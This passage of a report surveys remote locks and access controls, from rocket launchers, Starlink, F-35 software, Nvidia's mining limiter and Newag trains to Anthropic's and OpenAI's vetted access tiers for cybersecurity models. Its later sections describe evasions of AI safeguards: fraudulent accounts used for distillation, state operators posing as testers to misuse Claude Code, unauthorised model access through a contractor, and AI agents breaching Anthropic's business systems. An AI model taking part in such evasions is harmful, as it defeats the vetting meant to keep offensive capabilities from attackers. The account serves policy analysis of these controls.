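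The best-known report of a lock on a donated weapon concerns HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. It can fire guided rockets with a range of about 70 km, or a larger missile called ATACMS, which in some versions reaches about 300 km. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing US officials, that the Pentagon had modified the launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. The change was meant to reduce the risk that Ukraine would strike deep inside Russia and widen the war.

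The United States had not given Ukraine any ATACMS at the time, so the modification would have mattered only if Ukraine had obtained the missiles from another country. The United States later supplied them, and Ukraine first fired ATACMS in October 2023. If the report was right, either somebody had reversed the modification by then or Ukraine used launchers that never had it. No technical description of the change is public, so outsiders can't tell how hard it would have been for Ukrainian engineers to undo.

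### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, works more like a hosted AI model. The user owns the terminal, but SpaceX runs the network and can refuse to connect a terminal based on its location or identity. Ukraine's army has depended on Starlink since 2022.

SpaceX has confirmed some of its restrictions. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said later that year that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered existing coverage switched off, then corrected the account. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during a 2022 counteroffensive, but SpaceX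 called the report inaccurate.

Location was a poor basis for the lock because Russian troops had also acquired terminals and were using them on the same front. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government moved to a list of approved terminals, and unregistered terminals in Ukraine lost service. Ukrainian officials said that this disrupted Russian units. The list depends on honest registration, so a Russian unit could get round it by finding someone in Ukraine to register a terminal for it. That would be a fraudulent credential, the first of the five ways round a lock. But the operator can cancel a terminal as soon as it discovers the fraud, which nobody can do with a rocket launcher that has no connection to its maker.

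### Proposed locks on portable missiles

In 2014, after Islamic State captured American equipment from the Iraqi army, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued in Scientific American for building kill switches into weapons. American nuclear weapons already had coded locks called permissive action links. Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are an obvious candidate for similar controls, since one person can carry a missile that could bring down an airliner. During the Syrian civil war, analysts suggested giving rebels missiles that would expire after a set time or work only within a set area.

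The military objections are mainly about reliability. A soldier may have only seconds to fire at an aircraft and can't wait for a code. A missile that checks its location needs a satellite signal, which armies routinely jam. An enemy who learned how to trigger a remote switch could disarm a whole unit, and even an unfounded fear of this might make soldiers reluctant to carry the weapon.

A missile with an expiry date doesn't need a radio link, but the supplier has to predict how long the war will last. The hospital's offline malware box had the same weakness, though a hospital can go a week without malware analysis more easily than a unit under air attack can go without its missiles. A time lock also gives a thief a long time to work on the missile. The public record doesn't show that any of these proposals was used in a portable missile that entered service.

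### The F-35

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds and many US allies fly. In March 2025, after Washington cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, an old rumour resurfaced that the United States could disable allied F-35s remotely. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of such a feature. Belgium's chief of defence said he had "no indication that this is possible", and the Swiss defence department said nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside. Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage* collects these and other denials. The company wants to sell the aircraft and the governments have to defend buying it, so their statements are weaker evidence than an independent inspection.

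The jet's dependence on the United States is much better documented. TWZ explains that many of its electronic components come in sealed boxes, which the owner must send to designated facilities for repair. The ALIS network, which ODIN is replacing, manages spare parts and loads data onto the aircraft before each mission. The mission data files include details of enemy air defences and help the pilot choose a route that avoids detection. Partner countries pay for an American unit to program and test these files, and US policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, but Washington refused in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, whom TWZ quotes.

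If American support stopped, the jets would still fly at first. Their owners would use up spare parts and take components from some aircraft to repair others, while the mission data went out of date. The test from the start of this report asks what a product would do if its vendor disappeared. By that test, this is dependence on support rather than a gate, though the distinction might not reassure a government facing an immediate war.

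Buyers' access to the F-35 and control over it depend heavily on agreements with Washington. Israel negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. The United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. It needed no lock in the aircraft to withhold jets that Turkey had already paid for.

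On 15 February 2026, the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said on a podcast by the radio station BNR, "Just like your iPhone, you can jailbreak an F-35." He declined to elaborate. Jailbreaking a phone means removing the maker's software restrictions. In *Jailbreaking the F-35 Fighter Jet*, Schneier (2026) took Tuinman to mean making the planes accept third-party software.

The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026) replied that modern military aircraft normally run only software with a valid cryptographic signature. Someone who copied and altered the F-35's code would probably still need the signing keys and the systems engineers use to build and test the software. Even a successful modification wouldn't supply new parts or threat data, and the owner might lose its remaining support. The article suggests that Tuinman may have been talking about whether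 a country could maintain the software without American help, which would take far more than bypassing a single software lock.

If that reply is right, the F-35 has an important gate that controls which software may run, but not whether the jet may fly. The American side would hold the signing keys, so a buyer could keep using its existing software but couldn't easily replace it. The article presents this design as an inference from standard practice, because the details of the F-35's own security are classified.

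The F-35's code is secret, so outsiders can't confirm that it contains no disabling function, and Tuinman gave no evidence that the Dutch could change it. Even if no such function exists today, the owners rely on software updates from the United States and may not be able to check them fully. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote on X that "there is real dependency", but that a country relying on the United States for its targeting, communications, surveillance and munitions has more to worry about than the jet's software.

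## Case history: licence enforcement in commercial products

Commercial vendors mostly use locks to make customers pay, which gives those customers an obvious reason to break them. Under export law, the purpose of locks is to keep capabilities away from hostile governments.

### How a signed licence works

Intel sells some server processors with certain features switched off. A customer who later wants one of those features can buy a licence through Intel On Demand, a scheme Intel launched in 2023. Intel supplies a small file, and the processor turns the feature on if the file passes a check.

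The check relies on a digital signature. The vendor generates two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it builds into its devices. To issue a licence, it writes a short statement, such as "processor 4417 may use the compression feature until 31 March", and uses the private key to calculate a signature for it. The device uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the statement. If the customer changes "March" to "May", the test fails. Customers can read the whole licence, but without the private key they have no practical way to write a new one that passes the test.

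Including the serial number in the licence stops the customer from using it on two machines, which is why DJI tied its certificates to individual flight controllers. But someone who can make the device ignore the result of the licence check doesn't need a licence, and someone who steals the private key can issue licences that every device will accept.

An activation server lets the vendor withdraw access after the sale. The device periodically identifies itself to the server and receives a new licence, which is often short-lived. To withdraw access, the vendor can cancel the current licence on the server or let it expire without renewing it.

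### Online activation, offline licences and dongles

Online activation gives the vendor the most control, but the customer then depends on the vendor to keep the server running. When Adobe shut down the activation servers for Creative Suite 2, a set of design programs from 2005, it had to publish copies that needed no activation so that existing customers could reinstall the software they had bought.

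An offline licence is a file that the customer loads by hand, which suits factories and military sites without an internet connection. The vendor can't revoke it before it expires, so a shorter licence term gives the vendor more control but creates more paperwork for both parties.

A dongle is a small device, usually a USB stick, that holds a secret. Software protected by a dongle runs only while it is plugged in. The music program Cubase required one until 2022. A musician could carry the dongle from one studio to another, but two people couldn't use it at once, and losing it could mean losing the licence. A dongle is harder to copy than a file, but someone can still alter the program so that it no longer checks for one. Some proposals for licensing AI chips would build a similar secret into the chip.

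### Paying for features already in the product

In 2010 Intel offered a $50 code that unlocked extra memory and processing features in a cheap Pentium chip. Many customers resented paying to use parts of a chip they already owned, and Intel dropped the scheme the following year. BMW had a similar experience with heated seats. In 2022 it was charging British drivers £15 a month to use seat heaters already fitted in their cars, and in 2023 it said it would stop selling seat heating that way.

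The economic case for these locks is reasonable. Making one version of a product can be cheaper than making two, and customers who don't want the extra feature may pay less. Researchers have proposed the same pay-to-unlock scheme for language models' skills.

Tesla's use of such a lock was briefly more popular. In 2016 it sold a version of its Model S with a 75 kWh battery that software limited to 60 kWh. As Hurricane Irma approached Florida in September 2017, Tesla temporarily unlocked the rest of the battery for free so that owners in the area, most of whom hadn't asked, could drive further before recharging. Tesla granted the extra capacity remotely and then took it back, much as an AI company could with a capability of a hosted model.

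In 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin showed that they could turn on paid features in a Tesla without paying, and said a software update couldn't fix the flaw. At worst, the flaw meant some lost sales for Tesla.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that gamers wanted. The Ethereum network paid miners for doing many calculations, and Nvidia's cards were good at them. In February, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that tried to recognise Ethereum mining from the pattern of the calculations and roughly halved its speed. Games ran normally. Nvidia sold miners a separate line of cards instead of an unlock, and that line brought in about $550 million in its 2022 financial year.

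Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limiter. Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia released a driver that removed it on some machines. The company said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but people had already made copies. A signature check did not help because the driver came from Nvidia.

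The company added a revised limiter to more of its cards that May. Within months, a mining program had brought the limited cards up to about 70 per cent of their full mining speed. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and demanded that the company remove the limiter. The group also leaked certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software, and other criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. In May the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the affected cards.

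Four months later Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining, and the limiter no longer had much purpose. It had slowed miners to some extent for about 14 of the 19 months when it mattered. It is harder to tell whether gamers benefited, because a chip shortage was also raising prices, and cards sold for far more than list price through most of 2021.

### Tractors stolen from a Ukrainian dealer

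In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They sent some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away. CNN's source, a businessman who knew about the thefts, said the thieves couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The dealer could still track the machines by GPS.

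This kill switch made the harvesters much less useful to the thieves but didn't bring them back. The source said the thieves had found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and that they could still sell the machines for parts. CNN didn't report whether the consultants bypassed the lock.

The writer Cory Doctorow argued that the episode should worry farmers everywhere. If a company can disable a stolen tractor from another continent, a hacker who breaks into its systems or a government that can give it orders may be able to disable tractors during a harvest. Farmers also had older complaints about Deere's software, which restricted some repairs to authorised dealers. In 2017 the news site Motherboard found American farmers getting around those restrictions with unofficial Deere software, much of it from Ukraine.

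### The Newag trains

In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls passenger trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway. In 2021 the railway invited bids to overhaul them. According to the chronology in Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?", 2025), an independent repair company called SPS won against bidders that included Newag and a workshop in Mińsk Mazowiecki. By April 2022 SPS had trains that it couldn't start. It asked members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out why.

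The researchers concluded that the trains' own software was stopping them. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* explains that the original lock seems to have stopped any train that stood unused for ten days. Newag blamed SPS's work. Then two trains that were still waiting to go to SPS failed the same way. Newag got them running without revealing what it had fixed, and Dragon Sector later found that the limit on those two trains had changed to 21 days.

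Later versions of Newag's software also compared the train's GPS position with the locations of known workshops, iFixit reports. One batch of trains shut down while passing through Mińsk Mazowiecki station, leaving passengers stranded. The software on some trains also checked for replacement parts without a manufacturer-approved serial number, according to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs*.

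404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reported that Dragon Sector got the trains working again and that Newag demanded that the railway withdraw them from service. One of the researchers, Michał Kowalczyk, told iFixit that Newag had been charging about €25,000 per unlock. The railway apparently didn't know that its trains had a lock, whereas DJI published its zones and BMW advertised its subscription.

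Newag denies installing anything to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It says that maintenance is only about 5 per cent of its business and that it needs a reputation for reliability to sell new trains. It also says that SPS took on the work without a licence for the control software, and that unauthorised interference by hackers endangered passengers and may have caused faults.

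SPS called in the hackers after the trains had stopped, which counts against blaming the hackers for the original failures. Dragon Sector also maintained, in a statement quoted by Railway Technology, that the trains "still run on the original, unmodified software". According to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, Newag has since conceded in court that the researchers didn't modify the software.

Newag has sued SPS and three of the researchers. iFixit gives the details of two cases:

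- In Warsaw, Newag wants 6.453 million złotys (about $1.7 million) for copyright infringement and unfair competition. Woźniak dates the start of this case to 28 August 2024.
- In Gdańsk, it wants 5.1 million złotys for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights, a claim that covers damage to its reputation.

Newag's accounts for 2025, signed on 24 April 2026, list three court cases resolved during the year, and neither of these suits is among them (Newag, 2026). This is weak evidence that both suits were still undecided at the end of 2025, because the list appears in a note about money that Newag might owe to others.

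The copyright case may depend on who counts as a lawful user of the software. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag argues that the railway never bought a licence for the control software, so neither the railway nor anyone working for it had that right. It also argues that the researchers can't have corrected any errors if they didn't change the software. iFixit considers this hard to reconcile with Newag's complaint that they endangered passengers by changing it. The licence argument seems stronger, though it would mean that a railway can buy a train without the right to investigate why it won't start.

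According to Newag, Poland's competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the matter a private dispute. After the researchers went public in December 2023, Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right-to-Repair Nightmare* reported that the authority was investigating. Three more trains locked up, apparently in mid-2025. iFixit reports that Newag at first refused to unlock them, then relented.

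### Laws against breaking locks

In the United States, a person can break the law by bypassing a digital lock even without making an illegal copy. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 mainly to protect films, music and software, bans both circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying tools for doing so. The software in a tractor or a coffee machine is also a copyrighted work, so the law can protect locks on those products too. A first offence committed wilfully and for financial gain carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000.

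Courts have rejected some attempts to use section 1201 against competitors. In 2004 the printer maker Lexmark failed to stop a company from selling chips that made other firms' toner cartridges work in its printers, and a maker of garage-door openers lost a similar case over remote controls. But courts have since disagreed about whether the circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement.

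Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on bypassing digital locks. Repair exemptions now cover cars, tractors, medical devices and many consumer products, and in 2024 the Librarian added commercial kitchen equipment. iFixit, which sells repair tools and campaigned for several of these exemptions, gives McDonald's McFlurry machines as an example. The exemptions cover only the bypassing itself, so a farmer may be free to bypass a lock to repair a tractor, but a company that sold the farmer a tool to do it could still be breaking the law.

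Security researchers have a separate exemption for good-faith work on devices they have lawfully acquired. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected a proposed exemption for people testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office had advised that section 1201 wasn't the main obstacle, since the researchers were more worried that AI companies would close their accounts. It is also unclear how far the law applies to downloaded models, because courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights.

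Critics of these laws argue that vendors use them to protect profits. Techdirt describes Newag's locks as an attempt to monopolise repairs and drive up their cost. The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar allegation when it sued Deere in January 2025, and Deere denied it. Manufacturers usually answer that bad repairs are dangerous, which is true of trains and tractors. But if Newag did unlock trains for €25,000, no one could have told from the payment alone whether a rival had repaired the brakes properly.

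A vendor that profits from a lock has a reason to keep it after the danger has passed. DJI's lock only cost it money, so DJI had a reason to remove it. An AI company that restricted a hazardous skill and charged extra for access would have both safety and commercial reasons for the lock, and outsiders might struggle to tell why the company kept it.

### How much is a delay worth?

Game publishers often expect their copy protection to fail. Many pay for Denuvo, which makes a game hard to pirate until somebody breaks, or "cracks", the protection. *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, by William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimates what this delay is worth. It covers 86 games that used Denuvo on the online shop Steam between 2014 and 2022, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

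A crack cost a game about 20 per cent of its revenue if it came in the first week, but only about 5 per cent after six weeks. Six weeks of protection therefore saved roughly three-quarters of the money at risk. After 12 weeks, most games were earning so little that a crack made almost no difference. heise's *Games* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that publishers could then remove the protection "with minimal losses".

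Volckmann didn't have sales figures, so he estimated them from user reviews and player counts. He also had to rule out that crackers targeted certain kinds of game first. In a passage quoted by TweakTown, he says he relied on the "randomness" of when cracks appear, and heise notes that expensive or highly rated games weren't cracked any sooner than others. The exact percentages may be off, but early cracks plausibly cost much more than late ones, since games sell best when they are new.

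A dangerous AI capability doesn't lose its value to an attacker in the same way. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon can wait a year for a lock to fail, and the help may be just as useful then. Delay helps only if other people use the time to reduce the danger. This is often possible with software, because approved defenders who get a model several months before attackers can find and permanently fix many of the flaws that attackers would have used. Vaccines, stockpiles and better screening of DNA orders take longer, so a six-month lock might achieve little against a biological threat.

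A lock also only needs to last until an unlocked substitute is available, so a vendor might reasonably accept one it expects to fail around then.

The consequences of failure also differ. A publisher whose game is cracked in the first week loses a fifth of its revenue and can try again with its next release, but one successful attack with a pathogen could do more harm than the earlier months of protection prevented. Game crackers also usually publish their work, so the publisher soon learns that its protection has failed. Someone who secretly unlocked a dangerous skill in a downloaded model would have good reason to keep quiet, and defenders might go on planning as if the skill were still locked.

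## Access tiers at AI companies and how they have been circumvented

Nobody outside the company can remove the access check from a hosted model the way miners removed Nvidia's limiter. The vendor's main difficulties are deciding which customers should be granted access and detecting when someone else uses that access.

### How the tiers developed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some customers had legitimate reasons to ask questions that the classifiers would block. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that staff vetted these customers by hand and gave them models without that restriction. They considered whether each organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

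Anthropic recognised that an attacker might exploit an exemption by getting approved for one or by stealing an approved customer's API key. The company thought this unlikely, but it monitored how exempt customers used the models and paid outside firms to watch black markets for leaked keys, especially keys from exempt organisations.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. By June OpenAI had three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders could use the same model with safeguards better suited to their work. Customers who passed stronger checks could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on their own systems. In August OpenAI reorganised approved access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

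Anthropic took a more restrictive approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company didn't plan to release the model generally. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, as would more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

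On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new participants came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so participants had limited time to use their lead.

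In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for ordinary customers. Anthropic later explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it had made this possible by blocking dual-use security work on Fable 5. Blocking a whole category is easier than telling a defender's request from an attacker's, but more professionals then need an exemption. A reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards soon led to a government order that temporarily shut down both Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5.

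Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a smaller scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams but gave them no access to Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two schemes (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The company said its generally available models still "block most cyber work" and that it was trying to reduce false positives.

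### Anthropic's three tiers

The revised programme distinguishes defensive work from authorised attacks. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and a red team does the same while imitating a particular kind of adversary. Both may write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers these tiers:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
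|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration testing, red-teaming, exploit development | Attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
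| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The higher tiers have fewer safeguards only for security work. A customer with Specialized Access who asks a hazardous biology question faces the same safeguards as anyone else.

An individual applicant must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and describe its security work. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

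Red Team applicants must also prove that they do this work for a living. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and recent evidence of work for a client. Experienced testers whose company is less than a year old would therefore have to wait or earn a credential such as a CVE credit.

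The security requirements also rise with the tier. Defense customers need multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). From 15 December, they must use a kind that fake login pages can't defeat and stop using long-lived API keys. Red Team customers must also run background checks, use devices that the organisation controls and restrict outgoing network connections. Specialized customers must add single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection.

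Applicants attest to many of these controls, so Anthropic partly relies on their word, but its software enforces some rules directly. For example, if an API customer exceeds the user limit for the Red Team or Specialized tier, all its workspaces lose their special access until the customer is back within the limit.

Applicants for the Specialized tier must prove they have permission to test critical systems and must describe the work that Red Team Access still blocks. An electricity company doesn't qualify just because it runs a grid. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, but it hasn't published the government's criteria. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

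In October Anthropic also said it might turn an organisation away if defence is not its main business or if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity. The company also considers whether somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the customer to hand over access, which could rule out a legitimate firm in a country whose government has that power. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. By October Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, in a dispute that began over military uses of its models.

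### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most security teams. It covers malware analysis, incident response, code review and testing fixes. Both individuals and organisations can apply. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into software flaws. Only organisations can apply for Red, though a few individuals have access as an exception.

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. The last criterion probably favours a company whose software runs on millions of computers over a consultant with six clients. Signing a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

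OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. Since 1 October 2026, it has also required them to sign in with a physical security key, a small device that lets users prove they have it without revealing the secret stored inside. A passkey saved on a phone or computer doesn't meet this requirement. Like a software dongle, the key is hard to copy, which makes approved accounts harder to steal or sell in bulk.

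Organisations follow a separate process, and some models have their own conditions. An organisation that already has Red still needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialised security model. The model also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen API key alone wouldn't be enough to use it.

### One malware request in three states

Suppose a hospital's security analyst finds a suspicious file and asks GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models, to work out what the file does. The analyst uses Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

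If OpenAI hasn't approved the hospital, it applies standard safeguards to the request. OpenAI doesn't list malware analysis among the uses for this level. The system may block the request, slow it down or send it to a different model. Even if the request gets through, GPT-6 Sol may refuse it. The model may also answer, because the safeguards assess each request and don't catch everything.

If OpenAI has approved the hospital for Daybreak Blue but the analyst hasn't switched it on, the request gets the same treatment as before. Daybreak is off by default. The hospital's administrator has to enable it for the analyst, and the analyst has to turn on a switch in Codex before sending the request. OpenAI tells organisations to keep Daybreak away from services their customers use, and having it off by default makes accidental exposure less likely.

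Once both settings are on, GPT-6 Sol refuses less of this work, and the analyst will probably get an answer. OpenAI doesn't promise one, however, and a request that looks offensive or too ambiguous can still trigger a block after approval.

In December 2026 the result also depends on which model the analyst chooses. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, so the analyst would need Red for that. With Red, the hospital could also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and doesn't offer to ordinary customers. Approval can therefore change a model's safeguards or which models a customer can use.

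In all of these states, the model's weights stay on OpenAI's computers, or on a cloud partner's if the hospital uses Daybreak through Amazon, and the analyst never receives them. When OpenAI ends the grant, the hospital keeps its existing analyses but can't run new ones.

### Records, resale and withdrawal

A vendor that keeps no record of a customer's requests can screen each one as it arrives, but it may miss misuse that develops over several weeks and will struggle to investigate a complaint afterwards. Anthropic therefore requires data retention from customers in its programme, and by default it wants people to be able to review the requests that its automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support this review, so few of its customers can join.

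Some customers don't want a supplier to store details of their unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to a thief. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic is also working on a more general answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as zero data retention combined with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible organisations would store the data on cloud systems they control. At OpenAI, customers approved for Daybreak have to arrange zero data retention separately.

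Resale would undermine the vetting, since the vendor wouldn't know who the buyer was. By default, an Anthropic grant covers only work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, and its own staff must operate the model and review the results before a client sees them. Some defensive products can also qualify if their users can't direct the model or read its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let users write their own prompts. It can remove firms from the programme for serving customers without approval.

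Anthropic's reason is that someone with direct access can try to steer the model towards something harmful, while someone who receives only a finished patch has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic itself uses this approach in Claude Security, which has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code since August. OpenAI bans customers from reselling Daybreak or building it into products for others, except for approved companies in its partner programme.

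Both companies can revoke access. Anthropic's October rules listed no grounds for doing so. Its current rules mention policy violations but leave the decision to Anthropic's sole discretion. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

An individual can lose approval at OpenAI without misusing anything, for example by turning off the required security settings. Turning them back on doesn't automatically restore access. The user has to go through verification again and may not be approved, and support staff can't override the result. OpenAI also withdrew Blue from individuals affected by a technical fault in its verification process after correcting the fault. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't say how many people were affected.

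### Fraudulent accounts and regional bans

The largest documented evasion involved ordinary accounts rather than access granted for security work. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that are majority-owned from China or other unsupported regions. In February 2026 it reported that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the access came through commercial proxy services that resell it, and a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

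Anthropic said the three companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. It identified the campaigns from patterns in the traffic and account data, banned accounts and built tools to detect similar activity. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters had exploited most often. Students, independent researchers and new companies often have few documents to prove what they do, so stricter checks are likely to be harder for them than for large companies.

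That same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to disguise where their requests came from. In both cases, the companies themselves supplied the figures and attributions while also lobbying for tighter restrictions on Chinese competitors.

Banning an account stops further requests but doesn't retrieve the answers it has already received. If someone uses those answers to train an open-weight model, other people can download that model and get some of the copied skill without an account. A borrowed or fraudulent credential (the first of the five ways around a lock) can therefore help create an unlocked substitute (the fifth).

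In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. The group's operators had posed as security staff carrying out legitimate tests. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent about ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them, and told the affected organisations and the authorities.

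This case is one of the better arguments for access tiers. The operators only had to claim to be testers, because nobody checked. Today such a group would have to apply with identity documents and evidence of previous work, which would give investigators something to trace. A government agency can probably produce better false documents than an ordinary criminal, so the checks may work least well against the most capable attackers.

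### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Glasswing's participants were few and carefully chosen, but outsiders also seem to have gained access to its model. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg's anonymous source, a person familiar with the matter, supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The source said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

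According to Fortune's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's report, the group got in partly because one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group still had access when Bloomberg published the story, two weeks after the launch. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone further.

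Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, but did not confirm the details of the story. It doesn't appear to have published the outcome or said whether it had noticed the group before Bloomberg asked. If the report was right, the group bypassed the vetting of Glasswing partners by getting in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic could at least cut the users off, because the model was still on company servers.

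### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported that the agents had entered through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents hadn't reached model weights, source code or conversations with Claude.

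The two companies disagreed about how serious the intrusion was and whether it was legitimate. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research.

Neither side's account suggests that the agents could have approved an application or changed a customer's tier. But a vendor that controls who gets access is an attractive target. An intruder who gained that control wouldn't need to deceive a reviewer or steal an approved customer's account, just as the criminals who used Nvidia's leaked certificates didn't. Even a list of customers could help someone choose whose account to steal.

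This intrusion and the Mythos incident both began with an outside supplier. Anthropic asks Red Team customers to run background checks and control their devices. A lock on a hosted model also depends on the vendor, its contractors and the makers of the software it uses taking similar precautions.

### Complaints from researchers and small firms

The tiers also affect competition between security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that a firm's advantage used to come mostly from its talent, data and infrastructure, but now also comes from access to models. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products. Smaller rivals outside the programme had to compete without Mythos Preview for months, and may now also have to compete with Anthropic, which sells Claude Security.

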